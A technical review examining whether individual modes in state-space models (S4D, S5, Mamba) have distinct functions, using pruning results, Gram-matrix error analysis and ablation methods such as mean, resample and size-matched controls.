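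Modes can differ in importance without having different functions, though. Suppose two of the ten copies keep their full strength and the other eight carry the same signal at 1% strength. The ranked curve is unchanged, but removing five modes at random now gives 75% on average, the same as in the layer with separate jobs. Deleting either strong copy also gives 75%. The difference appears only when the results are split by kind of question, because deleting either strong copy breaks the fainter B questions and leaves the A questions intact. The large gap in S5 could therefore come from a network whose important modes all carry much the same information.

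Gwak et al. and Padhy et al. report each network's overall accuracy but don't break it down by class. They test many tasks, but each network learned only one, and a mode in the film-review network has no counterpart in the Pathfinder network. The results therefore can't show that one mode serves one task and another mode serves a different one.

Measuring accuracy per class would take little computation because the networks are already trained. Speech Commands has 35 words and 5,247 test recordings, or about 150 per word, so one changed answer moves a word's accuracy by roughly 0.7 points. That is too coarse to detect the small effects most single modes probably have, but it would show whether deleting a group of modes damages some words far more than others. Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern, as they do for the faint B questions above, so the comparison would need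 at least two groups whose deletion damages different words.

### A steep drop and a "wide margin"

Padhy and colleagues interpret the step in their curves as evidence that their score separates important from unimportant modes "with a wide margin". They take the smoother curves of other methods as a sign that those methods delete both types of mode throughout pruning.

A ranking that clearly separates important modes from idle ones doesn't show that the important modes have separate functions. In the joint layer, any reasonable score would put the two modes that matter far above the eight idle ones, yet those two do a single job together.

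The step is not strong evidence about the ranking either. Ten equal copies of a mode produce a step in any deletion order, because the output stays above the threshold until almost nothing is left. Conversely, if a hundred modes each hold a little useful information, accuracy declines gradually even under a perfect ranking. A more direct test would look for a gap between the raw energies of the weakest surviving mode and the strongest deleted one. The normalised scores would not work for this, because normalisation spreads out even identical scores.

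The sweep is also coarse compared with the number of modes that might matter. The S5 network for Pathfinder has six layers of 128 conjugate pairs, or 768 modes, so each 10% step deletes about 77. At the reported ratio of 80%, about 154 modes remain. The curve would look the same whether a sharp fall at the next step came from losing two crucial modes or from losing 77 that each mattered a little.

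The comparison with LAST is better evidence for the ranking. If AIRE-Prune's accuracies are right, its score finds many more modes that can be removed together without hurting accuracy than LAST's does. This is useful for compression, but the score doesn't show what the remaining modes do.

### Removing one mode at a time

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, deleted single modes from a trained S5-based network. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent with 50 modes to identify which of three stimuli, separated by delays, lasted longest. Ten agents averaged 88.1% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

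The researchers removed modes cumulatively from four trained agents, in two orders, and ran 25,000 trials at each stage. Accuracy stayed high until about 20 modes were gone when the fastest-oscillating modes went first, but it collapsed almost immediately when the slowest went first. In one agent, however, they also deleted each mode individually, and no single deletion did significant damage.

The single deletions suggest that the slow modes matter as a group and can tolerate the loss of any one of them. The cumulative curves alone might suggest that each slow mode stores something essential. But the first step of the slow-first order is itself a single deletion, so the collapse must build up over the next few steps.

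The modes' activity poorly predicted their importance. Lu and colleagues classified 21.0% of the modes as "time cells", which are active at a particular moment in the delay, and 61.8% as "ramping cells", whose activity steadily rises or falls. The two modes whose deletion reduced accuracy the most were not part of the time-cell sequence.

This experiment is a limited guide to ordinary S5 networks. Each of the agent's modes affects its decisions only by sending a spike when the mode's value crosses a threshold, so the modes' contributions don't simply add up. The researchers also measured only overall accuracy on a single task, so they could have missed that a mode was needed for one rare type of trial.

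Ordinary recurrent networks can show the same contrast between single directions and groups. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) identified the direction in the hidden state that best predicted each of several task variables, such as the colour of a stimulus or the network's choice. Removing any one of these directions at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, although each carried information about its variable. The paper tested for separate functions by deleting whole subspaces and measuring accuracy on each task.

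Which parts can be removed may also depend on the training run. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, rewrote the weights of small recurrent networks as blocks that hold the poles plus one-way couplings between the blocks, then deleted couplings. On a task of copying a fixed-length sequence, some couplings could be deleted with little loss in some trained networks, while others were essential. The set of harmless deletions varied across tasks and across trained networks. If the same holds for modes, a flat curve averaged over three networks shows that each network can lose some modes with little harm, but not that training on the task gives the same modes the same jobs each time.

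### Does tying a mode to a channel give it a role?

S4D lost a smaller share of its modes than S5 (25% against 33%). Gwak and colleagues suggest this is because S4D's channels give each mode "a certain role", but they did not test that explanation.

The difference between S4D and S5 is also smaller than it looks, because the S4D average covers eight tasks and the S5 average covers ten. On the eight shared tasks, S5 lost an average of 31% of its states. Without Image, where S4D's zero comes from a numerical precision failure, the averages are 29% for S4D and 31% for S5. On the five tasks where LAST pruned both networks, both averages are exactly 38%.

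The pattern is also inconsistent across tasks. S4D lost a larger share of its modes than S5 on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, and a smaller share on Pathfinder, Path-X and Speech Commands. On the three Long Range Arena tasks with figures for both networks, AIRE-Prune removed more from S4D than from S5 on ListOps and Text and less on Image, and both averages are 55%.

Even if S4D did tolerate less pruning, the difference could have other causes, such as its much larger state or the step size that its modes share within a channel. The unpruned S4D networks were also less accurate on all eight shared tasks, which may affect how much accuracy they had to lose.

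As part of this explanation, Gwak and colleagues say that assigning modes to channels gives each mode a very low H∞ norm. But by their own bound, deleting a low-norm mode does little damage unless the rest of the layer has an equally low gain. One could just as easily use the low norms to predict that S4D would tolerate more pruning.

Sharing a channel also doesn't show whether its 32 modes duplicate each other or work together. To support the idea of separate roles, one would need to delete modes from different channels and find that different behaviours fail. Deano and colleagues' results are weak evidence against separate roles, because S4D kept its accuracy on film reviews after losing 70% of its channels. However, fine-tuning could have moved any roles to the remaining channels.

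### Why fast modes go first

LAST tends to delete fast-decaying and fast-oscillating modes first. Gwak and colleagues therefore suggest that future training methods could avoid creating such modes. They also suggest that S5's standard initialization may work well because it creates fewer fast-oscillating modes, which are those whose continuous-time value a has a large imaginary part.

However, the score itself produces much of this pattern. Write a = −α + iω, where α is the decay rate and ω the frequency. Converting to discrete steps multiplies the input weight by (e^(aΔ) − 1)/a, so a mode's peak gain is

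‖b‖‖c‖ · |e^(aΔ) − 1| / (|a|(1 − e^(−αΔ))),

where b and c are the learned weights before conversion. For a mode that doesn't oscillate, this is exactly ‖b‖‖c‖/α. A mode that decays ten times faster, with the same learned weights, therefore has a squared score 100 times lower. AIRE-Prune's energy score has a milder version of the same bias, since it falls roughly tenfold when αΔ is small.

The effect of frequency is less obvious because it depends on the product ωΔ. With weights of 1, four example modes have these scores:

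| Value of a | Step size Δ | Steps per cycle in the sequence | Peak gain | LAST's H∞ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.01 | no oscillation | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| −5 | 0.01 | no oscillation | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| −0.5 + 1000i | 0.001 | 6.3 | 1.92 | 3.7 |
| −0.5 + 1000i | 0.1 | 11.8 | 0.011 | 0.00011 |

The last two modes have the same continuous-time value, but their scores differ by a factor of about 33,000. The mode with the lower score oscillates more slowly in the sequence. It turns by 100 radians per step, 0.53 radians short of 16 full turns, so it appears to rotate slowly backwards from one step to the next. A mode with a large imaginary part therefore doesn't always respond to fast changes in the input. Imaginary parts above 1,000 occur in the S5 networks that Gwak and colleagues examined, but their plot of the deleted modes omits the step sizes needed to identify such cases.

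The bias does not fully determine the result, because training can give a fast mode large weights. LAST's deletions on Path-X were also nearly harmless, so the network worked almost as well without those modes as a group. But this doesn't show that their speed was the reason.

Initialization is another possible source of the pattern. Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models*, trained S4D on CIFAR images for 100 epochs and found that the modes' imaginary parts, which set their frequencies, moved by only 1.43% on average. The real parts changed by an average of about 1,000 times their starting size, although a few extreme modes may account for most of that figure. The researchers explain the difference by showing that the training signal for a mode's frequency comes mostly from errors near that frequency and fades quickly further away, so a mode that starts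 at an unhelpful frequency tends to stay near it.

When pruning removes high-frequency modes from a network whose modes were initialized by formula, it mostly removes modes that the formula put there. They may be dispensable because the task doesn't need fast oscillations, or because training failed to use them. *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models* (2025) shows that S4D's standard starting values tend to confine the most informative part of a layer's response to a narrow band of low frequencies. Those values aren't always the best choice. Yu and colleagues raised S4D's average on the Long Range Arena to 88.26% by rescaling the starting frequencies and adjusting how strongly training responds to high frequencies.

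Two results that don't depend on a norm score suggest that slow oscillations are important. Lu and colleagues removed modes in order of frequency and found that the slow ones mattered more, at least for comparing durations. Orvieto and colleagues' network learned Path-X only when its poles started with small angles. Neither result shows that fast modes are useless on other tasks.

A simple control would be to compute LAST's scores on the same S5 network before training. If the fast-decaying and high-frequency modes already had the lowest scores, the formula and the starting values would be enough to explain the pattern. If those modes had the lowest scores only after training, the network would have learned to rely on them less.

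## Do the same modes matter for every input in Mamba?

S4D and S5 apply the same weights at every step, so giving each mode a single score at least makes sense. In Mamba, a layer that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023 for language models, most of these weights depend on the token (the word or word fragment) that the layer is processing. A mode can therefore matter a lot in one passage and hardly at all in the next, so a ranking computed once may be wrong for much of the text.

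### What the token changes

In Mamba-1, the original version, each channel has its own small set of modes, usually 16. They follow

xᵢ(t) = exp(Δ(t)aᵢ)·xᵢ(t−1) + Δ(t)Bᵢ(t)u(t),

and the channel's output is

y(t) = g(t)·(Σᵢ Cᵢ(t)xᵢ(t) + D·u(t)),

where u(t) is the channel's input and g(t) is a gate that scales the output. The numbers aᵢ are negative and stay fixed after training. The layer computes the write weights B(t), the read weights C(t) and the step size Δ(t) from the current token. Because each aᵢ is real, the modes fade without oscillating. All channels use the same B(t) and C(t), so a token that makes B₃ large writes strongly to mode 3 in every channel.

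The step size controls how quickly stored values decay. A stored value shrinks by the factor exp(aᵢS), where S is the sum of the step sizes since the layer stored it. With aᵢ = −1 and a step size of 0.1, about 37% of a value remains after ten tokens. If one of those tokens has a step size of 3 instead, about 2% remains. How long a mode retains a value therefore depends on the text, but the relative decay rates of modes in the same channel do not, because those modes share one step size. A mode with aᵢ = −4 always decays four times as fast as one with aᵢ = −1.

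The H∞ norm and the impulse-response energy both assume a fixed pole and fixed weights. Using average values in the formulas would score a system that the network never runs. Padhy and colleagues leave the estimation of energy under input-dependent weights to future work.

### The exact contribution of each mode

The modes still don't feed into each other, and the output is still a sum over them. Bhattacharya uses this to measure each mode's contribution on real text. Mode i adds

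mᵢ(t) = g(t)Cᵢ(t)xᵢ(t)

to the output at token t. Deleting a set P of modes removes exactly their contributions, so over a passage the energy of the error is

Σᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ, with Gᵢⱼ = Σₜ mᵢ(t)mⱼ(t),

where i and j both run over P. The table of numbers Gᵢⱼ is called a Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are the modes' energies on that passage, and the other entries are cross terms, as in fixed layers but measured on text instead of derived for white noise.

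Suppose three modes make these contributions over four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Mode 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 7 |
| Mode 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The cross term between modes 1 and 2 is −6, so deleting both loses an energy of 6 + 7 − 12 = 1. Deleting mode 3 alone loses 2, although mode 3 has the lowest energy of any single mode.

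For a channel with 16 modes, the Gram matrix has 136 distinct entries. Once these are computed in one pass over a passage, they give the exact error for any of the 65,536 possible subsets of modes without running the network again.

To check the method, Bhattacharya first rebuilt layer outputs from the mode contributions. These matched the outputs of the standard Mamba-1 code to a relative error of at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. The second check compared the predicted pruning error with the error measured after masking modes in the running layer. It covered 4,464 configurations, combining every layer of five models with six passages and 4, 8 or 12 remaining modes per channel. The paper gives the median relative deviation as 10⁻⁶ in the body and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the abstract, and the largest was 3.6 × 10⁻⁵.

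This confirms that the code implements the algebra correctly, but the formula covers only the state-space output inside one layer. Pruning modes there also changes the input of every later layer, so the effect on the model's predictions needs a separate measurement.

### A fixed set against a set chosen for each passage

To test whether the same modes matter everywhere, Bhattacharya took 96 passages of 1,024 tokens, divided equally between English prose, code and technical text. The models were Mamba-1 networks with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and two networks of the later Mamba-2 design. Half of the modes in each layer had to go, and there were two ways of choosing them:

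- A fixed set kept the modes with the highest average energy on half of the passages. Its error came from the other half.
- A same-text set kept the modes with the highest energy on the very passage used to measure the error.

The result is the ratio of the same-text set's error to the fixed set's. A ratio of 1 means that choosing modes afresh for each passage brings no benefit. At the most affected layer of each model, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the same-text set roughly halved the error. Because these errors are square roots of energies, the same-text set lost between about a fifth and a third as much energy as the fixed set.

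Most layers showed a smaller effect. In the smaller Mamba-1 models, the affected layers formed a band about two-thirds of the way through the network. For the 130-million-parameter model, the median ratio was 0.70 in that band and close to 1 in the last layers. In the larger Mamba-1 models the affected layers were scattered, and in Mamba-2 the effect appeared throughout the network.

Some of this advantage is automatic. Bhattacharya proves that, if one ignores cross terms, a set chosen with hindsight can never do worse than a fixed one. Any variation in the modes' energies from passage to passage lowers the ratio, whether or not it is related to the content. So a ratio below 1 doesn't by itself show that the network assigns different modes to different kinds of text.

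A more direct measure is how much the top half of the modes changes between two passages. Bhattacharya reports this as a Jaccard distance, the fraction of modes in either set that are not in both. In the 130-million-parameter model, the median distance between passages from different domains was 0.29, which corresponds to sharing about 6.6 of the top eight modes. Two halves of the same passage had a distance of 0.22, or about 7.0 shared modes. Two random sets of eight would share four on average.

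Most of the important modes stay the same across domains, and most of the turnover occurs within a single passage. Turnover was higher between domains than within them in all 368 layers of the eight models, but not by much. In the pilot experiment, turnover between domains was 1.28 times turnover within them, below Bhattacharya's pre-registered threshold of 1.5. Bhattacharya therefore treats turnover only as supporting evidence.

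A small turnover can still cause a large error if the modes that change places carry much of the energy. This seems to happen in layers that use many modes. Bhattacharya estimates the effective number of modes in a channel as (Σeᵢ)²/Σeᵢ², where eᵢ is the energy of mode i. The formula gives 1 if one mode has all the energy and 16 if 16 modes share it equally. This effective number was about two in the first and last layers and rose to between five and eight in the middle of the network, where the shifts were also largest. The formula leaves out cross terms, so it counts two large modes that mostly cancel as two.

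### Why the important modes change

B, C and Δ could each cause the shift. Bhattacharya recomputed the mode contributions with one of them fixed at its average over the corpus, and measured the error ratio again:

| Signal fixed at its average | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write weights B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read weights C | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
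| Step size Δ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The Mamba-1 figures are medians over the affected band, and the Mamba-2 figures are medians over all layers. Fixing B almost removed the shift, fixing C removed about half of it, and fixing Δ had almost no effect. The result for Δ makes sense because the step size multiplies the writes to all the modes in a channel by the same factor, so it can favour one mode over another only by changing how fast they fade.

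A change in the strength of the layer's output does not explain why fixing B flattened the ratio, because the ratio was still 0.97 after the output was rescaled to its original energy.

Bhattacharya also calls B "largely sufficient" to produce the shift, but the evidence for this is weaker. With C and Δ fixed and only B varying, the ratio was 0.87, a gain of 0.13 from choosing modes afresh, compared with 0.30 in the real layer. B is necessary for most of the shift, but more than half of it seems to need B and C to vary together. This isn't surprising, since a mode contributes only when the layer both writes to it and reads from it.

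The slowest modes varied most from passage to passage. Bhattacharya scores a mode's instability as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of passages in which the mode is among the top half. The score was about 0.28 for fast modes and 0.78 for the slowest tenth, which correspond to being in the same half for about 92% and 73% of passages. The slow modes also had more than ten times the median energy of the fast ones. They collect writes over a long stretch of text, so their contents depend heavily on that text.

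### What pruning does to predictions

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Bhattacharya removed half of the modes from seven of the eight models, leaving out the 370-million Mamba-1, and measured perplexity on new passages. The results for the other Mamba-1 models and Falcon-Mamba were:

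| Model | Unpruned | Fixed set by energy | Hankel-style score | LAST-style allocation | Same-text set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 12.38 | 14.16 | 14.52 | 25.78 | 11.84 |
| Mamba-1, 790M | 8.05 | 8.78 | 9.29 | 12.23 | 7.75 |
| Mamba-1, 1.4B | 7.52 | 8.25 | 8.49 | 8.62 | 7.31 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 6.82 | 7.43 | 7.64 | 8.41 | 6.66 |
| Falcon-Mamba, 7B | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 | 4.44 |

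The Hankel-style score combines how strongly text writes to a mode with how strongly the layer reads it. The LAST-style column uses LAST's rule for dividing the kept modes between layers, but with measured energies in place of H∞ norms. Its poor results therefore don't show how well LAST works on the S4D and S5 networks it was designed for.

Bhattacharya did not compute these two scores for Mamba-2, but the other results were similar. The fixed set raised perplexity from 12.30 to 13.58 in the 130-million-parameter model and from 8.07 to 8.53 in the 780-million-parameter model, while the same-text set lowered it to 11.00 and 7.33.

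The choice of modes matters. In the 130-million-parameter model, removing half of them at random raised perplexity to 127, compared with 14.16 for the fixed set.

The last column looks too good, because a network with half its modes removed predicts better than the complete one. The modes are chosen using the whole passage, including the tokens the model has yet to predict. Each of the many channels keeps one of 12,870 possible combinations of eight modes, so the choice can carry a lot of information about those tokens. When Bhattacharya chose the modes on the first half of each passage and scored the model on the second half, the improvement over the unpruned model disappeared. The paper therefore presents the last column as an upper limit on what a better choice could achieve, not as a usable method.

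Realistic ways of choosing modes recovered little of the possible gain over the fixed set. Choosing modes from the first 512 tokens of a passage recovered 25% of that gain on the rest of the passage in the 130-million-parameter model and 18% in the 790-million-parameter model. Using a separate fixed set for each domain recovered only 2–6%.

The last result counts against the idea that some modes are for code and others for prose. A linear classifier could identify a passage's domain from the mode energies with 99.7% accuracy, but knowing the domain barely helped to decide which modes to keep. According to Bhattacharya, the set of important modes changes substantially within a few hundred tokens, so whatever drives the changes is more local than the type of text.

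Pruning also affected some tasks much more than others. On LAMBADA, where the model has to guess the last word of a passage from the wider context, the fixed set lowered the 790-million-parameter model's accuracy from 63% to 41%. Choosing the modes using the passage itself recovered 86% of the lost accuracy, though with the same unfair advantage as before. On two sets of short reasoning questions, removing half the modes had almost no effect.

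### GHOST and the shared decay rate in Mamba-2

Mamba-2 divides its channels into groups called heads, and each head has a state of 128 components per channel, compared with 16 in Mamba-1. The larger state takes up much of the memory the model needs to generate text. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) shrinks the state by removing the components that contribute least.

Their score for a component is based on its squared stored value times its squared read weight, averaged over sample text. They prune the layers in order and recompute the activations after each one, so the scores in later layers reflect the earlier pruning.

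The researchers first tested whether weight size could replace this measurement. Across all 6,144 components of the 1.3-billion-parameter model (48 layers of 128), they found no positive correlation between weight size and measured activity. Some components had small weights and high activity, and others the reverse. Removing half of the components by weight size raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 13.17 to 29.34, while random removal raised it only to 17.77.

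GHOST raised it to 14.23, an increase of about one point. The increase ranged from 3.2 points for the 130-million-parameter model to 0.7 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. The 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 16.16 at 70% removal and 25.07 at 90%.

The GHOST ranking needs little text. Cutting the sample from 128 passages to eight raised perplexity after pruning from 14.23 to 14.28, and shortening the passages from 2,048 tokens to 128 raised it to 14.27. Bhattacharya reran GHOST on the two smaller Mamba-2 models and found that switching from its default sample text to a mix of prose, code and technical text changed perplexity by about 0.1. A component's average importance therefore seems fairly stable, even though its importance varies from passage to passage.

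In the same comparison, ranking by average output energy gave slightly lower perplexity than GHOST (13.58 against 13.86, and 8.53 against 8.71). Bhattacharya also found that the released GHOST code prunes nothing, and gives no warning, on machines with Mamba's fast kernels installed, so anyone repeating the experiment should check for this.

Menezes and Kyrillidis's tests on other tasks cannot support their claim that GHOST finds components that are fundamentally important, and not just important for English prose. They chose the components on WikiText-2, then tested the pruned model on programming and elementary mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the original model solved 11 (6.71%), the model pruned with GHOST solved 9 (5.49%), and a randomly pruned model solved 7. On the mathematics questions, pruning with GHOST raised accuracy from 21.43% to 25.66%. These questions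 have four options, so the original model did worse than guessing and the pruned one did about as well as guessing. Pruning by weight size, which ruined the model's perplexity, also gave 25.66%.

Their results on other tasks are more informative:

| Task | Unpruned | GHOST, half removed | Random half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 65.55% | 51.76% | 31.21% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 73.34% | 73.12% | 70.89% |
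| ARC-Easy (school science) | 64.23% | 63.72% | 59.55% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 29.95% | 29.10% | 28.07% |

As in the Mamba-1 experiment, removal mainly hurt performance on the task that depends on long context. Even random removal lowered scores on the other tasks by only a few points, so those tasks provide little evidence about whether a ranking is good.

The components of a Mamba-2 state are also less distinct than the modes of Mamba-1. According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), Mamba-1 gives each component its own decay rate, while Mamba-2 gives one rate to the whole head. All the components in a head therefore have the same pole at every token. As with two equal poles in a fixed layer, any mixture of these components evolves as independently as the components themselves.

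Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, use this to compress the state along mixtures instead of single components, following the idea of balanced truncation. They write the state of a head as a table H with one column per component, which the layer updates as

H(t) = α(t)H(t−1) + x(t)B(t)ᵀ,

where α(t) is the head's decay factor and x(t) its input. Because α(t) is a single number, multiplying the whole equation by a fixed matrix Q gives an equation of the same form for HQ. The layer can therefore store HQ instead of H, and if Q has fewer columns than H, the state is smaller. In Mamba-1, where each component has its own decay, this step would fail.

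Halving the state in this way raised WikiText-2 perplexity by an average of 0.3 points over five models, against 1.6 for GHOST. The GHOST paper reports the same 1.6 average for these models, so the comparison looks fair to GHOST. The 0.3 figure also reflects the benefit of giving some layers more of the state than others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using mixtures instead of single components. Shang and colleagues measured that effect directly in the 130-million-parameter model. When they kept 32 of the 128 dimensions, the best mixtures retained 96.6% of input-output energy by their measure, and the strongest ranking of single components retained 70.0%.

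The original components aren't completely arbitrary, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry of B and C before using it. Shang and colleagues therefore have to apply Q at every token instead of building it into the weights. But nothing about how a head stores information favours the original components.

Like Bhattacharya, they found that layers differ. Most layers mainly hold a running average, and a few carry most of the long-range associations. When they cut the state to a quarter, giving every layer the same size preserved only 5% of the original model's ability to recall five digits from earlier in the text. Giving larger states to the layers that needed them preserved 77%, but worsened perplexity by 7%. They report that models whose perplexity differs by only 2% can differ sixfold in recall.

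### Other pruning results on Mamba

Padhy and colleagues also applied AIRE-Prune to Mamba networks that they trained on three tasks from the Long Range Arena:

| Task | Unpruned | Removed by LAST | Accuracy | Removed by AIRE-Prune | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.98 | 20% | 81.32 | 45% | 81.19 |
| Retrieval | 72.14 | 45% | 71.37 | 60% | 71.45 |
| Image | 69.82 | 45% | 69.13 | 80% | 68.97 |

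Padhy and colleagues describe the losses as negligible, but the loss on Text is 1.79 points, above the one-point limit they use elsewhere. The unpruned networks were also much weaker than the S5 networks, by about 19 points on Retrieval and 17 on Image. The results suggest that a score designed for fixed weights can still rank modes usefully in a small Mamba classifier. They don't show whether the score works for language models, which Padhy and colleagues think need a different estimate.

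*SparseSSM* (Tuo and Wang, 2025) prunes the numbers that set the decay rates. Mamba-1 stores each aᵢ through its logarithm, as aᵢ = −exp(ℓᵢ), and the method sets half of the ℓᵢ to zero. Each pruned mode stays in the network with aᵢ = −1 and still stores and releases information. The method picks the modes for which ℓᵢ² times the summed squared stored value is smallest, so it tends to pick modes whose aᵢ was already close to −1. A small loss of accuracy would therefore show that the network tolerates less precise decay rates, not that half of its modes are idle. The 2025 abstract reports that pruning without further training caused no loss of accuracy on tasks. The later ICML 2026 abstract reports "only limited performance degradation".

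In *PerfMamba*, Asif, Kashaniyan and colleagues (2025) rank the components of a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model by average step size and remove those with the smallest. They report that removing up to 30% of the components reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7% over four question-answering tasks. Removing between 30% and 70% reduced it by an average of 12.2%.

There is good reason to doubt this ranking. Menezes and Kyrillidis point out that all components in a Mamba-2 head share one step size, so the step size can't distinguish between them. A large step size also makes a head forget faster, so keeping the components with the largest step sizes tends to keep the shortest memories. When Bhattacharya ranked the modes of a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model by step-size activity and removed half, perplexity rose from 12.38 to 52.5. The PerfMamba tasks were unlikely to expose the problem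 because they mostly involve short questions. Accuracy on one of them, OpenBookQA, stayed at 20–22% at every pruning ratio, which is no better than guessing on questions with four options.

### Can a mode still have a fixed role?

A mode whose importance changes with the input could still have a fixed role. For example, a mode that records whether a bracket is open would have high energy in code and low energy in a novel, so it would move in and out of the top half even though its role stayed the same. The energy of a general-purpose mode, which the write weights fill with whatever the current passage requires, would also vary between passages. The Gram matrix measures how much each mode contributes but not what it contributes, so it can't be used to distinguish these two kinds of mode.

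If modes had roles tied to whole types of text, using a separate set for each domain would have helped much more than it did. The slow modes, which one would expect to hold long-term information, have the least stable importance. In Mamba-1, a mode's decay rate relative to the others in its channel stays fixed, which limits what the mode can do but doesn't determine what information it stores. In Mamba-2, all components of a head decay at the same rate, so a role could just as well belong to a mixture of them.

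The usual pruning experiments could also easily miss modes that matter only in particular passages. Suppose one mode has an energy of 100 in one passage out of 50 and none in the others, while a second has an energy of 3 in every passage. The first averages 2, so a fixed ranking by average energy deletes it first. Average perplexity would hardly change, because 49 of the 50 passages are unaffected, but the model would lose whatever the mode did in the remaining one. So even if pruning half of a Mamba model causes only a small average loss, the deleted modes may have had specific and even important functions. The much larger losses on LAMBADA suggest that some of them helped the model remember long contexts.

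## Can ablating a mode show what it does?

Pruning experiments measure how many modes a network can lose. To find out what a particular mode does, researchers have to remove it and see which behaviour fails. Interpretability researchers call this ablation, though the operation can be the same as in pruning. In *On Pruning State-Space LLMs*, Ghattas, Hassid and Schwartz (2025) removed half of the state components from a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, and its average accuracy over six tasks fell from 60% to 47% before any fine-tuning. That average is the main result for compression, but it doesn't show whether the loss was concentrated in one task or spread across all six. Even a breakdown by task could not trace a failure to a particular component, because the experiment removed half of them at once.

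### What takes the mode's place

In a layer with fixed weights, setting a mode's contribution to zero at every step is the same as deleting the mode. But the contribution may never be zero in normal operation. Suppose a mode with a pole of 0.99 and a weight product of 0.02 receives pixel brightnesses that vary independently around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Its output settles near 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so it is nearly the same for every image. Setting it to zero shifts the input of the next nonlinear function by about 1.0, or 28 times the output's standard deviation. Accuracy could collapse even though the mode carried almost no information about any image.

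Mean ablation replaces the mode's contribution with its average, which in this example removes only the small variation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that zero is an arbitrary replacement, whereas an average deletes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. The choice of replacement can matter a lot. Forgione and colleagues could remove far more modes when they replaced each one with a fixed multiple of the current input instead of zero.

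A mode's average also changes along the sequence, because the mode starts at zero and builds up. With a pole of 0.99 and a steady average input, it reaches about 10% of its final level after ten steps and 99% after 500, so a single average for all steps would be wrong early on. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each token position and describes a variant that finds the replacement constant by optimisation.

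Resample ablation replaces a mode's value with its value on a different input. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), this is probably the most principled option, because the network produces every substituted value itself. It can also give a different result from mean ablation. Suppose a mode contributes +1 or −1 equally often and feeds into a rectifier. Mean ablation substitutes 0, a value the mode never takes, and the rectifier outputs 0. With resampling, the rectifier outputs 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5.

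A stored value that is realistic for one mode can be unrealistic in combination with the values of the other modes. For the modes with poles 0.90 and 0.89, an input energy of 0.36 brings both stored values to 1, but bringing one to 1 and the other to 0 takes an energy of 75. Replacing only one of the values therefore puts the layer in a state that ordinary inputs almost never produce. Taking both values from the same substitute sequence avoids this.

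Because modes have memory, one can also overwrite a mode at a single step. If its value at step k is x, setting it to zero changes the value j steps later by −λʲx. The mode loses what it stored before step k and then records normally. If zeroing a mode during a delay breaks recall, but zeroing it just before the item arrives does not, the mode was probably holding the item. Deleting the mode for the whole sequence cannot separate these cases.

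### One mode or a group?

Deleting modes one at a time can understate their combined effect. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured this for whole blocks of an image classifier that combines Mamba and attention layers. In the smallest model, replacing the output of any one of the six Mamba blocks with its average lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 0.08 to 0.28 points. These six losses add up to 1.06 points, but replacing all six outputs at once lowered accuracy by 3.90 points. For the six attention blocks, the joint loss was 20.58 points, about seven times the sum of the single losses. Across three model sizes, the ratio of the joint loss to the sum of the single losses ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

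Overlap between modes can also make them seem more important than they are. If two modes cancel each other, deleting either one alone changes the output a lot, but deleting both changes it little. An experiment therefore needs to remove modes both individually and together.

An ablation can do damage because of its size as well as its content, so Kousar and Zia repeated each one with a control of the same size at the same place, made by shuffling the channels of the original disturbance. In the smallest model, the most damaging single ablation lowered performance by 1.13 points, and its shuffled control lowered it by 1.29. Averaged over the 12 blocks, real ablations and controls differed by only 0.016 points. Ranking the blocks by ablation alone would therefore have mostly shown where the network is fragile.

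The control can detect when content matters. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier built only from attention and feed-forward layers, one real ablation caused a drop 4.2 points larger than its control did. Content also mattered for groups of blocks in the Mamba classifier. Disturbing all six Mamba blocks with shuffled versions that kept the alignment between blocks caused a drop of 1.80 points, compared with 3.90 for the real ablation. These results are for blocks, each containing thousands of modes, but the same control would work for a single mode's contribution.

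Averages taken from the wrong inputs can hide such differences. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images from 224 to 384 pixels and recomputed the averages, real ablations lowered performance by 0.23 points more than their controls did. The difference disappeared when they used the averages from the smaller images.

### Where to measure the effect

The effect of deleting modes on the layer's output can be calculated exactly from their contributions, as in Bhattacharya's Gram matrices. The effect on the final prediction also depends on later layers, which can respond to the change. In language models, later components sometimes partly restore what an ablation removed, a form of self-repair described in *The Hydra Effect*. A small change in the prediction is therefore weak evidence that a mode did nothing.

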